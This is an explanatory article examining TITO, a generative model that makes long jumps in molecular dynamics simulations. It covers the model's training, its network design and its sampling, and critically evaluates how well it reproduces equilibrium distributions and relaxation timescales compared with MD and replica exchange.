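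DeepJump also weakens the claim in the Chalmers press release that nobody had previously used a method for many molecules to predict changes so far beyond the length of its training examples. DeepJump's training trajectories lasted 500 nanoseconds each. In one test, dos Santos Costa and colleagues started proteins in a stretched-out shape and ran 300,000 jumps of one nanosecond. Every protein folded in at least some of the runs. The jumps added up to 300 microseconds, which is 600 times the length of a training trajectory and on the same order as the thousandfold extension that Olsson described for TITO.

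TITO is still new in the range of chemistry it covers. Timewarp and DeepJump handle only chains of the standard amino acids, while TITO also handles small organic molecules with many kinds of chemical group. It places every atom, whereas DeepJump leaves out the hydrogens. DeepJump also produced chemically impossible structures for proteins, such as chignolin, that are much smaller than those in its training set, and its accuracy fell as the jumps grew. With its mid-sized network, the error in the free energy of folding rose from 1.2 kT for 1-nanosecond jumps to 3.4 kT for 100-nanosecond jumps. *Protein Language Model Embeddings Improve Generalization of Implicit Transfer Operators*, a later paper on protein versions of TITO, calls DeepJump's transfer to these small proteins limited, although Olsson co-wrote it and is not a neutral judge. The TITO paper's careful wording about being first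 is therefore better supported than the press release's.

### The training data

TITO is in fact two trained models with the same design, one for small molecules and one for tetrapeptides.

The small molecules come from MDQM9-nc, a dataset that draws on QM9, a standard collection of molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen. The "nc" stands for non-cyclic, meaning that none of the 12,530 molecules contains a ring, although most drugs do. The simulations ran in a vacuum and used the general Amber force field (GAFF), which covers ordinary organic molecules. Their length depended on the size of the molecule, with a median of 36.5 nanoseconds. Viguera Diez and colleagues kept some molecules out of training for testing.

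The tetrapeptide simulations came from Klein and colleagues, who had made them for Timewarp using implicit water. TITO was trained on 1,457 tetrapeptides, just under 1% of all possible sequences, with 50 nanoseconds of simulation for each. It was tested on 92 others, with a microsecond for each. The TITO paper calls these 92 "larger molecules", but according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, *Timewarp datasets*, they are also chains of four amino acids.

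Klein and colleagues report that these simulations used a time step of half a femtosecond, so each 50-nanosecond run took 100 million steps and the whole training set took about 146 billion. They list the temperature as 310 kelvin, which is body temperature, though the TITO paper describes it as room temperature. The friction setting randomizes a molecule's velocity over about 3 picoseconds, which is much shorter than nearly all the lag times in TITO's training.

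Each of these 50-nanosecond runs is only ten times as long as a 5-nanosecond jump that TITO must learn, so most runs will contain no example of a rare crossing. But the 1,457 peptides together provide more than 14,000 separate 5-nanosecond intervals, and many of the peptides share the same amino acids and twist about the same kinds of bond. TITO depends on being able to apply what it learns from a crossing in one molecule to another.

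### One step of training

TITO learns by flow matching, a way to train a neural network to turn random noise into samples of a wanted distribution. ITO used a related method, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data bit by bit. In TITO each training example goes through the following steps:

1. The program picks a molecule, a moment t in its simulation and a lag time Δt.
2. It reads two configurations from the simulation: x_now, at time t, and x_later, at time t + Δt.
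3. It draws x_noise, a random cloud of points with one point for each atom.
4. It picks a random number s between 0 and 1 and mixes the noise with the later configuration.
5. The network receives the mixture, together with s, x_now and Δt, and predicts a velocity for every atom.
6. The program compares the prediction with the correct velocity and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

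The mixture in step 4 is a straight line from the noise to the later configuration:

x_s = (1 − s) x_noise + s x_later

At s = 0, x_s is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the configuration from the simulation. The velocity is the rate at which x_s changes as s increases, which is x_later − x_noise. It is unrelated to how fast the atoms move in the real molecule, and s is unrelated to physical time.

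The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the squared error averaged over all such examples:

L = average of ‖v(x_s; x_now, Δt, s) − (x_later − x_noise)‖²

where v is the network's prediction.

A molecule with a single coordinate shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the noise is −0.5, the coordinate in the later configuration is 1.2, and s is 0.25, a quarter of the way along. The mixed position is then

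0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.2 = −0.075

and the correct velocity is 1.2 − (−0.5) = 1.7. If the network predicts 1.5, this example adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum of squared errors. Travelling at the correct velocity for the remaining three-quarters of the way covers 1.275, which leads from −0.075 to exactly 1.2.

Any agreement between TITO's results and physics comes from imitating simulations that obey physical laws. The training loss has no term for energy, forces or the Boltzmann distribution. It includes no explicit rule that atoms repel when they come too close, and it doesn't directly reward the correct long-run share of each arrangement. The claim that TITO's results are consistent with physical laws therefore needs testing, because the design doesn't guarantee it.

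Schreiner and colleagues spread ITO's training lags evenly across orders of magnitude, so lags of around 10 steps came up about as often as lags of around 100. The supplement to TITO's preprint instead lists a uniform distribution. For small molecules, whose longest lag is 1 nanosecond, 90% of the training examples therefore have lags above 100 picoseconds and only 1% have lags below 10 picoseconds. A user who picks a very short lag to watch a molecule cross a ridge is therefore using TITO where it had relatively few training examples.

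### How one network produces many outcomes

Because the network gives a single velocity for each input, TITO needs the noise to send the same starting configuration to different valleys.

During training, many combinations of noise and later configuration can produce the same mixed position, and the network's input doesn't identify which one did. The squared-error loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the average of the velocities for all of these combinations, weighted by how likely each one is. The mathematics of flow matching shows that if the network learns these averages perfectly, following them from s = 0 to s = 1 turns the noise into exactly the right distribution.

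In the two-valley example, the molecule's coordinate is 0 in valley A and 1 in valley B, and the noise is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In one nanosecond, 1% of the molecules that start in A end in B. With only one coordinate, two paths can never cross, because if they met they would have the same velocity and continue together. The highest noise values therefore lead to the highest final positions, so the top 1% of draws, those above about 2.33, end in B. For a 5-nanosecond jump, the chance of ending in B is about 4.6%, and the cutoff falls to about 1.68.

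In this example, learning a transition probability means learning where that cutoff lies for each starting configuration and lag time. The noise is the only source of randomness in a jump, so TITO returns the same later configuration whenever the starting configuration, lag time and noise are the same.

### Rotations, identical atoms and mirror images

Rotating a molecule in empty space changes its coordinates but not its energy or behaviour. A network that didn't account for this would have to learn the same motion separately for every orientation. Klein and colleagues trained Timewarp on randomly rotated copies of its examples. TITO is instead built so that rotating the input rotates the predicted velocities by the same amount, a property called equivariance. Listing the atoms in a different order only reorders the output in the same way.

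Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, mirror images that cannot turn into each other without breaking a bond. The two forms of a drug can act differently in the body, so the model must distinguish them. When Schreiner and colleagues first built ITO on an existing network that treated mirror images alike, its samples occasionally flipped from one form to the other. They fixed this by adding cross products, which combine two directions in space in a way that lets the network distinguish left from right. TITO uses a modified version of the same network.

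TITO also uses symmetry to make the paths from noise to molecule shorter and less tangled, so they are easier to learn and follow. This step is called equivariant optimal transport. For example, if two identical atoms on a line should end at −1.2 and 0.9 but are assigned noise points at 1.0 and −1.0, each atom must travel about two units, and their paths cross. Swapping the noise points reduces the distances to 0.2 and 0.1. Before computing the correct velocity, TITO's training program finds the best such assignment, then rotates the noise cloud to fit the later configuration as closely as possible.

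### The network

The network treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points joined by lines. Each line is labelled as a single, double or triple bond, or as an interaction only through space, so a user must supply the molecule's bonds along with its starting configuration. In each of the network's five layers, every atom receives information from all the other atoms and updates its own description, a list of 64 features.

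Connecting every atom to every other lets distant parts of a molecule influence each other directly, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of atoms. A molecule of 40 atoms has 780 pairs, while one of 400 atoms has 79,800, about a hundred times as many. Schreiner and colleagues had already said that this limited the size of system ITO could handle, and TITO also connects every pair of atoms.

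Each TITO model took three days to train on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, or 288 processor-hours. Timewarp's tetrapeptide network, which had 400 million adjustable weights, took three weeks on four processors of the same type. Each model is trained only once, so the computing time is spread over every molecule it is later used to simulate. Generating the training simulations takes additional computing time.

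### Drawing the next configuration

To make a jump, TITO begins with fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities in small steps. The outer loop below chains the jumps into a trajectory:

```
x = starting configuration
repeat for each jump:
    y = random noise, one point per atom
    for i = 0, 1, ..., K-1:
        s = i / K
        y = y + (1/K) * v(y; x, lag time, s)
    x = y
    save x
```

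Here K is the number of small steps within a jump. In the earlier one-number example, with K = 4 and a constant velocity of 1.7, y would go from −0.5 to −0.075, 0.35, 0.775 and 1.2. In practice the velocity changes from step to step, because the network's average shifts as the outcome becomes clearer.

This is why a jump needs several steps. A molecule on top of the ridge may be equally likely to end in A, at 0, or in B, at 1. At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about the outcome, so the average velocity points to the midpoint between A and B. If TITO took the whole path in one step, every draw would land at 0.5, back on the ridge, where the molecule almost never stays. With a perfectly trained network, a noise value of 1 would end at 0.73 after two steps, but at 0.99, almost exactly in B, if the path were divided into four.

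Real molecules have many more coordinates, and Viguera Diez and colleagues used between 20 and 100 steps per jump. They found that a small number of steps was enough to get the long-run shares right, but accurate relaxation timescales needed more. For their main comparison on small molecules, they chained 640 jumps of 57 picoseconds for a total of 36.5 nanoseconds, the median length of the training simulations. At 20 steps per jump, that takes 12,800 runs of the network. MD would need 36.5 million steps of one femtosecond each. The speed-up is smaller than the ratio of these two numbers because a run of the network takes far more computation than an MD step.

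Errors can build up when TITO chains jumps. In training, x_now always comes from an MD simulation, but after the first jump in a chain, it is TITO's own output, including any small distortions. If the network responds to a slightly stretched bond by stretching it a little more, the error can grow with each jump until the configuration no longer resembles anything in the training data. Klein and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier polymer model, which, like TITO, had no accept-or-reject check to remove bad configurations. For large molecules, Viguera Diez and colleagues suggest a different remedy, alternating TITO's long jumps with short runs of ordinary MD so that the force field can pull the atoms back into place.

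## Whether TITO visits each molecular shape as often as it should

TITO isn't directly trained to visit each shape with the correct long-run frequency, so a series of its jumps isn't guaranteed to reproduce the Boltzmann distribution. Viguera Diez and colleagues compare this risk to that of a language model writing fluent but false text. TITO might produce plausible configurations that the molecule would never adopt, or produce real ones far too often.

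The two-valley molecule shows how easily this could happen. At equilibrium, equal numbers cross each way, so the share of molecules in each valley depends only on the ratio of the two crossing probabilities, 0.01 from A to B and 0.03 from B to A. In MD, the force field fixes that ratio. TITO learns each probability from separate examples, and its design doesn't tie one to the other. If it learned 0.02 instead of 0.03 for the return, the mistake would affect only 1% of the molecules in B in any single jump, but B's share would rise from 25% to 33%, an error of about 0.4 kT in the free-energy difference.

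Physicists call this equality of crossings detailed balance when it holds between every pair of configurations. In the doctoral thesis *Deep generative models for molecular dynamics and design*, which includes the TITO paper, Viguera Diez (2026) argues that guaranteeing detailed balance would give learned models of motion a firmer theoretical basis.

### Starting at equilibrium

Viguera Diez and colleagues tested TITO on molecules outside its training set. They started it from configurations taken from MD runs and compared the configurations before and after TITO moved them. If TITO preserves the Boltzmann distribution, each copy of the molecule will have moved but the overall distribution will look the same.

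A single jump would be a weak test. The faulty model above, started with the correct 25% in B, would have 25.25% there after one nanosecond and about 31% after 36. A model in which nothing moved would pass perfectly. Viguera Diez and colleagues ran a more demanding test, chaining hundreds of jumps to cover 36.5 nanoseconds for each small molecule and 125 for each tetrapeptide. This gave errors time to build up, except in crossings that take much longer than these simulations.

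The researchers measured the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Suppose that a grid divides the map of the first two slow coordinates into small cells, and that p and q are the shares of MD's and TITO's configurations in each cell. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all the cells. The result is 0 if every cell has the same share in both distributions, and 1 if the two have no cell in common.

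The divergence had a mean of 0.097 and a median of 0.087 for small molecules, and a mean of 0.042 and a median of 0.036 for tetrapeptides. On a scale from 0 to 1, even fairly large errors can produce values this small. The table gives two simple errors, calculated from the formula, that would produce each value. The two highest values belong to small molecules that the researchers chose as examples of poor agreement.

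| JSD | Share the model gives to B, if the true share is 25% | Or: true share of a state that the model misses completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.036 (median tetrapeptide) | 46% | 7% |
| 0.087 (median small molecule) | 59% | 16% |
| 0.21 | 78% | 36% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 55% |

TITO's typical errors are probably milder than this, because many small mismatches and chance differences between samples also raise the score. Two samples of 10,000 configurations from the same distribution, spread evenly over 1,000 cells, would score about 0.04. As a rough baseline, a plot in Viguera Diez's thesis shows average divergences from replica exchange of about 0.04 to 0.09 for both ordinary MD and TITO. The typical scores are therefore compatible with good agreement, but they can't distinguish noise from a valley that TITO visits too often or too rarely.

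TITO scored better on tetrapeptides than on small molecules, even though tetrapeptides are larger. One likely reason is that the reference simulations for tetrapeptides were much longer and so sampled the equilibrium more completely.

### When TITO and MD disagree

A high divergence could mean either that TITO generated a false state or that the MD run was too short to reach a real one.

The first clue came from relaxation timescales. For most molecules, TITO's roughly matched MD's, and Viguera Diez and colleagues attribute most of the high divergences to minor numerical differences. In some molecules, though, TITO's motion relaxed much more slowly. Poorly chosen slow coordinates make relaxation look too fast, so the researchers infer that TITO was crossing to states missing from the MD runs. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that those states are real, because a spurious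 energy valley would also slow TITO's relaxation.

They therefore compared TITO with their replica-exchange runs, which reach rare states more easily. They used two measures, both based on the cells that contain configurations from both methods. Coverage is the share of replica exchange's configurations that fall in those cells, and precision is the share of TITO's configurations that do.

Suppose that replica exchange finds the molecule in A for 75% of the time and in B for 25%. A short MD run that never leaves A then has a coverage of 75% and a precision of 100%. A model that visits both valleys but spends 10% of its time in an invented valley C has a coverage of 100% and a precision of 90%. The averages over the test molecules were as follows:

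| Method compared with replica exchange | Mean coverage | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| MD, 36.5 ns | 93% | 98% |
| TITO | 98% | 95% |
| TITO, then 10 ps of MD from each configuration | 98% | 97% |

MD's median coverage was 98%, well above its mean. A 36.5-nanosecond run therefore covered most of the molecules adequately but covered a minority poorly, and TITO improved on MD most in that minority.

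Neither measure tests whether TITO visits each shape in the right proportion. One visit is enough to count a cell, so a model that split its time equally between A and B would score 100% on both measures. The scores also depend on how long each method runs. According to the published paper, TITO covered 32 microseconds per molecule, almost 900 times as much simulated time as MD. The extra time raises coverage, which is a fair advantage for a faster method. It also tends to lower precision, because a longer run reaches rare cells that a one-microsecond reference missed.

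MD and replica exchange use the same force field, so the 2% of MD configurations outside the shared cells must come from limited sampling. TITO had 5% outside, which fell to 3% after 10 picoseconds of ordinary MD. Such a short run will rarely carry a molecule over a high energy barrier, so most of TITO's excess over MD was probably slightly distorted configurations that the force field returned to known low-energy regions.

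### Propiolamide

The most thoroughly checked case is a propiolamide, a small molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond next to an amide group, which was not in TITO's training data. In 36.5 nanoseconds of MD, the molecule never reached the valley where it should spend most of its time. Viguera Diez and colleagues started TITO from that MD run, outside the dominant valley. TITO crossed into the dominant valley and then occupied each valley in proportions close to those from replica exchange. This is a harder test than starting at equilibrium, because a model that barely moved would fail it.

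During the crossing, one twist angle changes sign while several others rearrange. To check it with ordinary MD, the researchers ran 32,000 simulations of 500 nanoseconds each, or 16 milliseconds in total. These simulations confirmed that the valley exists and gave a relaxation timescale of 1.98 microseconds, about twice TITO's 0.97 microseconds.

The slow relaxation explains why the first MD run failed. If only the two valleys matter, a molecule in the less favoured one has a 1% to 2% chance of leaving it within 36.5 nanoseconds. Each of the 32,000 runs lasted a quarter of the relaxation timescale, so by its end only about a fifth of any initial imbalance between the valleys would have disappeared. Together the runs can give a good measure of how fast molecules cross. Replica exchange is better evidence for the share in each valley, because the raw shares from the runs would depend heavily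 on where they started.

TITO could improve on its training data here because it learns the probability of each move from a given starting point. Those probabilities can be correct even when the starting points are badly distributed, and they determine how often each configuration appears in the long run. A model trained to copy how often each configuration appears in runs like this one would learn that the dominant valley is empty.

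But this molecule's short run contained no crossings, so TITO must have learned from crossings in other molecules. A control experiment supports this. Viguera Diez and colleagues trained an identical network on a single run of the propiolamide, as long as those in the training set, and it did not find the missing valley. This makes it unlikely that any such network would find the valley just by spreading its samples widely. However, the control network also had far less data, and the experiment doesn't identify which other molecules supplied the necessary examples.

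Olsson and colleagues later cited this case as one where better simulations showed that supposed hallucinations were real, and they say short reference simulations like these miss rare events. "Short" is relative, though: Viguera Diez's thesis calls the 36.5-nanosecond run "short MD", while the published paper calls it "long MD".

### How far beyond the training data

Olsson described a thousandfold extension in the press release, but according to the paper, TITO accurately samples motions about a hundred times slower than its training data.

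The two claims seem to measure different things. In the coverage test, TITO generated 32 microseconds for each molecule, about 880 times the length of the median training run and close to Olsson's thousandfold figure. But a long trajectory can consist of fast motions repeated many times. The propiolamide's slow crossing, at 1.98 microseconds, is 54 times the length of the training run, and TITO got its timescale wrong by a factor of two. For small molecules, the thousandfold figure therefore describes how long TITO was run, and the slowest motion checked in this detail supports a figure closer to fiftyfold.

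The total simulated times are uncertain. For the propiolamide, the caption in both the preprint and the published paper gives 160 microseconds of TITO simulation. The preprint's table of settings lists 50,000 jumps of one nanosecond in a batch of 32, which would total 1.6 milliseconds if the batch is 32 parallel chains. For the coverage test, the caption gives 32 microseconds, but the table implies 128 microseconds.

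The disagreement hardly affects the conclusion for the propiolamide. Even if the caption's number is right, each of 32 chains would have run for 5 microseconds, about five times TITO's own relaxation timescale, which is long enough to remove more than 99% of the initial imbalance. The disagreement matters more for the coverage test, where a fourfold difference in length could change how many rare cells TITO visited.

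### States that neither simulation found

TITO also predicted some states that appeared in neither MD nor replica exchange. Viguera Diez and colleagues suggest that these are "physically valid states rather than artifacts of the learned dynamics". Their argument has four steps:

1. TITO places some configurations in regions that neither reference visited.
2. When ordinary MD starts from these configurations, they remain in the same regions for about a nanosecond.
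3. A molecule that remains in a region under the force field's own forces is in a genuine energy valley.
4. The new states are therefore real, and the reference simulations missed them.

The evidence for the second step comes from four test molecules that Viguera Diez and colleagues chose as examples. They describe these states as "missing or poorly sampled" in replica exchange, so the reference had visited at least some of them, though not often. The four cases show that TITO can find unfamiliar valleys, but they don't show what fraction of its unfamiliar states would pass the same test.

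A molecule on an energy slope would normally slide off within picoseconds, so one that stays for a nanosecond is very likely in an energy valley of some kind. The researchers also found that short MD runs from TITO's configurations brought the overall distribution slightly closer to the one from replica exchange. Most of that improvement came in the first 10 picoseconds, as one would expect if the configurations needed only a small adjustment.

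A nanosecond of stability cannot establish how often the molecule should be in a given shape, because the test measures how fast the molecule leaves, not how often it arrives. Suppose that a molecule stays in a valley C for 10 nanoseconds on average. After one nanosecond of MD, about 90% of the runs that started in C will still be there. If the molecule enters C from elsewhere after an average wait of 100 nanoseconds, it spends about 9% of its time in C. If the average wait is 10 milliseconds, the share is one in a million. The stability test gives the same result in both cases.

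TITO would be badly wrong if it put 2% of its configurations in a valley whose true share was one in a million. Its error in that valley's free energy would be kT ln(20,000), or about 10 kT. If replica exchange doesn't find a valley, that is some evidence that few molecules occupy it. A microsecond of simulation with copies at up to 1,000 kelvin should usually find a valley that holds several per cent of the molecules, unless an exceptionally high ridge surrounds it.

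A very high ridge could also mean that TITO has produced a different compound, either by turning a left-handed molecule into its right-handed form or by flipping the groups at the ends of a double bond. Counting that compound as a new state of the original would be a mistake. Replica exchange would be unlikely to reach it, because ordinary force fields don't allow bonds to break and twisting a double bond takes a great deal of energy. TITO's network can distinguish left from right, which makes a change of handedness less likely. Since the new compound would be stable in MD, a nanosecond of stability wouldn't rule out either error, but checking handedness and double bonds directly would.

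Starting replica exchange in the disputed states could test whether TITO visits them as often as it should. If those states kept a substantial share of the samples as the run went on, the original reference had missed them. If they emptied and stayed nearly empty, TITO was visiting them too often. Until that test is done, the evidence that some of these states exist is much stronger than the evidence that TITO spends the right amount of time in them.

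### Energies that are slightly too low

TITO also has to reproduce the fast vibrations of bonds and angles within each valley. Its distributions of bond lengths and angles closely matched MD's in a tetrapeptide outside the training set. Viguera Diez and colleagues show this for bonds from carbon to hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. The main error they found was that the fast motions varied slightly too little, so TITO's configurations had systematically lower energies than MD's.

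A molecule at room temperature should be vibrating, so a lower energy is not necessarily an improvement. If a bond behaves like a spring, its energy grows with the square of its distance from the preferred length and averages ½kT at equilibrium. If a model made the spread of every such vibration 5% too narrow, the average energy of each would fall to 0.95², or about 90%, of the correct value, a loss of roughly 0.05 kT. A molecule of 40 atoms has 114 internal motions, and if all of them behaved like springs, the total loss would be about 5.6 kT. Errors too small to notice in any one bond can therefore add up to shift the energy of the whole molecule, making it look slightly too cold.

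The published energy comparison plots only the non-harmonic energy, which leaves out the spring-like terms for bonds and angles. Those terms are the stiffest in the force field, so they are the most sensitive to small errors in position. The close match is good evidence only about the remaining terms, such as those for twists and for atoms that aren't bonded to each other.

A few picoseconds of ordinary MD can largely correct the fast vibrations, and this takes little compute. The group used the same fix in an earlier method, which Viguera Diez describes. A generative model chose the slow twists of a small molecule, and short MD runs then settled the bonds and angles. But runs this short correct errors only within a valley. If TITO has put 33% of the molecules in B instead of 25%, nearly all of them will still be in the same valley after 10 picoseconds, and the shares will be about as wrong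 as before.

The tests support the claim that TITO comes close to the equilibrium distribution of the force field that produced its training data. This is narrower than the claim in Chalmers University of Technology's press release that TITO's results are "consistent with the laws of physics". None of the tests compared a predicted share with a laboratory measurement, so they could not reveal an error in the force field.

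## Whether TITO gets the speeds and pathways right

TITO's advantage over a Boltzmann emulator depends on its timing, so its speeds and pathways need separate tests. To test the speeds, Viguera Diez and colleagues mainly compared relaxation timescales in TITO's trajectories with those in MD, again using molecules outside the training set.

### Measuring a relaxation timescale

Viguera Diez and colleagues estimated timescales with VAMP, the variational approach to Markov processes. VAMP works like TICA, except that it can weight the molecule's features differently at the start and end of the lag time. The resulting correlation, a singular value σ, replaces the eigenvalue λ in the earlier timescale formula. The two are equal if the motion obeys detailed balance. A correlation of 0.6 after 250 picoseconds, for example, gives a timescale of about 490 picoseconds.

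For each molecule, the researchers listed the ten slowest timescales from MD and from TITO in order, then averaged the relative differences:

error = average of |t_MD − t_TITO| / t_MD

This formula caps the error from a timescale that is too short at 100%, but doesn't cap the error from one that is too long. It also pairs timescales by rank, so it compares TITO's slowest motion with MD's slowest, even if the two involve different parts of the molecule.

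### How large the errors are

| | Small molecules | Tetrapeptides |
|---|---|---|
| Median timescale error | 19% | 43% |
| Mean timescale error | 55% | 120% |
| Median VAMP-2 gap | −0.072 | −0.961 |
| Mean VAMP-2 gap | −0.388 | −1.300 |

The means are almost three times the medians because a minority of molecules have very large errors. If nine out of ten small molecules had an error of 19%, the tenth would need an error of about 380% to bring the mean to 55%. For tetrapeptides to have a mean error of 120%, some of TITO's timescales must be more than twice as long as MD's. A chemist with a new molecule can't assume that the median applies, because these figures can't be used to predict which molecules will have large errors.

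Some of the disagreement comes from MD itself. If a small molecule waits 10 nanoseconds on average in each of two valleys, a run of 36.5 nanoseconds contains three or four crossings, and a count that small is uncertain by about half. *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) collects separate contributions from specialists in Markov state models. Two of them, Giuseppe Giangreco and Amedeo Caflisch, warn that estimates of speed are very sensitive to incomplete sampling.

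The faster motions in each set of ten are also hard to measure. TITO simulated the small molecules in steps of 57 picoseconds. Over one step, the correlation of a motion with a 10-picosecond timescale falls to 0.003, which sampling noise can easily hide.

The tetrapeptide errors are harder to explain this way. Their reference runs lasted a microsecond, which would allow about a hundred of the crossings in the example and reduce the uncertainty to roughly 10%. Yet TITO's errors were larger for tetrapeptides than for small molecules. More computation might reduce them. Viguera Diez and colleagues show that the timescale error falls as TITO takes more small steps within each jump, and this comparison used 20 steps for small molecules and 40 for tetrapeptides.

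The paper describes TITO's predictions of relaxation as "quantitative" across more than three orders of magnitude in timescale. A typical error is small compared with that range, and also small when converted to energy. The waiting time grows exponentially with the height of a ridge, so a timescale 43% too long is equivalent to a ridge about 0.36 kT too high, or 0.2 kilocalories per mole. Chemists conventionally call a calculation chemically accurate if it is within 1 kilocalorie per mole, and an error that large would change a timescale about fivefold at room temperature.

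But the paper doesn't use the word "quantitative" consistently. It calls TITO's results for longer peptides only "qualitatively consistent" with MD, although the four examples it plots have errors of 8% to 58%, not clearly worse than the tetrapeptide median of 43%. The two molecules it presents as representative in the main comparison also make TITO look more accurate than it typically is. The small molecule's error is 11%, well below the median of 19%, and the tetrapeptide's is 8%, well below 43%. "Quantitative" is reasonable if it means that TITO typically comes well within a factor of two. It would mislead a reader who expected errors of about 10%, or who expected every molecule's error to be close to the median.

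### Why TITO often looks slower than MD

The VAMP-2 score measures how much slow motion a trajectory contains. It is the sum of the squared singular values, so each motion adds between 0 and 1, and slower motions add more. The gap is MD's score minus TITO's:

gap = Σσ²(MD) − Σσ²(TITO)

A negative gap means TITO is slower than MD. Both medians are negative, so TITO was slower for more than half of the molecules in each group.

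The size of a gap is hard to interpret because the score barely changes once a motion is much slower than the lag time. At a lag of one nanosecond, the gap between the earlier two-valley molecule and its ten-times-slower version is only −0.07. Changes in motions that relax in about one lag time affect the score more. If ten such motions each became 43% slower, the gap would be about −1.1, close to the tetrapeptide median. A single very slow motion that appeared in TITO but not in MD could also produce a gap of nearly −1.

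Viguera Diez and colleagues favour an extra motion as the explanation for the molecules with the largest excess. They rely on the variational principle, which puts an upper limit on estimated timescales. Any coordinate that someone might choose to follow is a mixture of the molecule's independent motions. Its correlation after one lag time is therefore a weighted average of their eigenvalues:

correlation = (c₂²λ₂ + c₃²λ₃ + …) / (c₂² + c₃² + …)

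Here c₂, c₃ and so on are the amounts of each motion in the mixture, and λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the slowest one. λ₁, the equilibrium eigenvalue, equals 1 and drops out. An average cannot exceed its largest value, which here is λ₂, so a poor choice of coordinate can make a molecule look faster than it is, but not slower. The researchers therefore conclude that TITO's extra slowness comes from states that the MD run missed.

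The conclusion doesn't follow from the principle alone, because the upper limit applies only to estimates of the same dynamics. For estimates from MD trajectories, the limit is the molecule's true timescale under the force field. For estimates from TITO's trajectories, it is the true timescale of TITO's learned dynamics, which could be slower than the real dynamics. If TITO learned crossing probabilities ten times too small, its timescale would be about ten times too long. Estimates of that timescale would still be within the limit, even though TITO had found no new state.

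The argument is weaker still because the limit holds strictly only with unlimited data. VAMP selects the weights that correlate best in the trajectory it is given, so chance patterns in a short trajectory can push an estimate above the limit. The argument also weakens if TITO's dynamics don't quite obey detailed balance. Their singular values can then be larger than their eigenvalues, which would make the dynamics look slower than they are.

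For small molecules, other evidence supports the researchers' explanation. Replica exchange confirmed several states that TITO reached and short MD runs missed. The slow motion in the propiolamide was also real, and TITO made it too fast. The explanation has less support for tetrapeptides, which show by far the larger excess of slow motion. The researchers ran replica exchange only on the small molecules, and the microsecond reference runs for tetrapeptides are less likely to have missed a state.

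A more direct check would compare how often TITO and MD cross between valleys, counting only the valleys that appear in both sets of trajectories. If TITO crosses less often, its dynamics are too slow, whether or not it has also found new states.

### One tetrapeptide from a single start

The earlier comparison of one long jump with five short ones used the tetrapeptide AYTG (alanine, tyrosine, threonine and glycine). Viguera Diez and colleagues started 50,000 copies from one configuration and gave each a single jump, at five lag times from 50 picoseconds to 5 nanoseconds. Then they mapped where the copies landed along the first two slow coordinates.

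The population should spread in stages because the initial imbalance in each independent motion decays at its own rate. After a given lag, the share remaining is e^(−lag/timescale). The table shows this share for three illustrative timescales, which are not AYTG's.

| Lag time | 100 ps timescale | 1 ns timescale | 10 ns timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ps | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 ps | 37% | 90% | 99% |
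| 500 ps | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1 ns | less than 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 5 ns | about 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

At 50 picoseconds, then, most copies should still be near the start, with only their fast motions randomized. By 5 nanoseconds, they should have spread over all the valleys except those behind the highest ridges. TITO's populations spread this way, and the researchers report close agreement with MD at all five lags. This agreement is stronger evidence than a match between timescales because it also tests where the molecules go.

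The MD results in this comparison are partly reconstructed. Running 50,000 MD simulations of 5 nanoseconds each would take 250 microseconds of simulated time, so the researchers instead built a Markov state model from existing MD data. This Markov model can confirm that TITO sends the right share of molecules to each region, but it blurs any effect of the exact starting configuration.

The comparison with five shorter jumps used short jumps of 10 picoseconds to 1 nanosecond and gave closely similar results, so the Chapman–Kolmogorov condition holds at least approximately for this molecule. The 10-picosecond jumps are a difficult test because only about 0.2% of the tetrapeptide training examples had lags that short.

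However, free-energy plots are not very sensitive to errors in speed. Suppose one 5-nanosecond jump carried 6% of the copies over a ridge into a valley, and five 1-nanosecond jumps carried 4.6%. The first figure would be 30% higher, but the curves would differ by only 0.27 kT in that valley, on a scale that spans several kT. Five jumps are also far fewer than the 500 the researchers chained for each tetrapeptide in their main comparison. Long chains of jumps became unstable in the largest peptides they tried, all of which were longer than those in the training set.

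### What the positions leave out

Leaving out the atoms' velocities introduces memory, which can cause errors. Weare and Dinner describe a standard test for this kind of problem, which is to lengthen the lag time and see whether the estimated timescales level off, as they should once the memory has faded. Viguera Diez and colleagues plotted AYTG's five slowest timescales over a range of lags and found that TITO's stayed close to MD's throughout. This is expected, because friction erases the velocities within a few picoseconds.

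Memory is also a poor explanation for TITO's main error, which is that its tetrapeptides relax too slowly. At lags much longer than a few picoseconds, a model that ignores a slow hidden variable usually relaxes too fast, for the same reason that a model built on a poorly chosen coordinate does.

The objection is stronger when a model also leaves out the surrounding water molecules. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained SupraTITO on simulations of many peptides in water, but left the water out of the model's input and used jumps of 2.5 nanoseconds. It reproduced how long pairs of peptides tend to stay in contact, but modestly underestimated some of the longest-lived contacts. Missing memory would cause an underestimate like this, but other faults could too.

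One remedy is to use longer jumps, but these lose detail and leave fewer independent training examples. Another is to give the model some history. Christians, Wojnar and Pak (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics*, do this for small proteins and chains of alanine, using a stretch of the recent trajectory to predict the next move. Their coarse-grained model represents groups of atoms as single particles, which discards more information than TITO does. History can help. In a nine-unit peptide that Weare and Dinner discuss, a correction for memory cut the lag time needed for accurate crossing times by about a factor of ten. In TITO, though, every earlier configuration would add another full set of atomic positions to the input.

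### Encouraging consistency or training for it

Training TITO on many lag times encourages its long and short jumps to agree but does not guarantee it. They would agree if the network learned every lag time perfectly. In practice it makes errors, and the errors at different lag times may not match because the training loss never compares a long jump with a chain of short ones.

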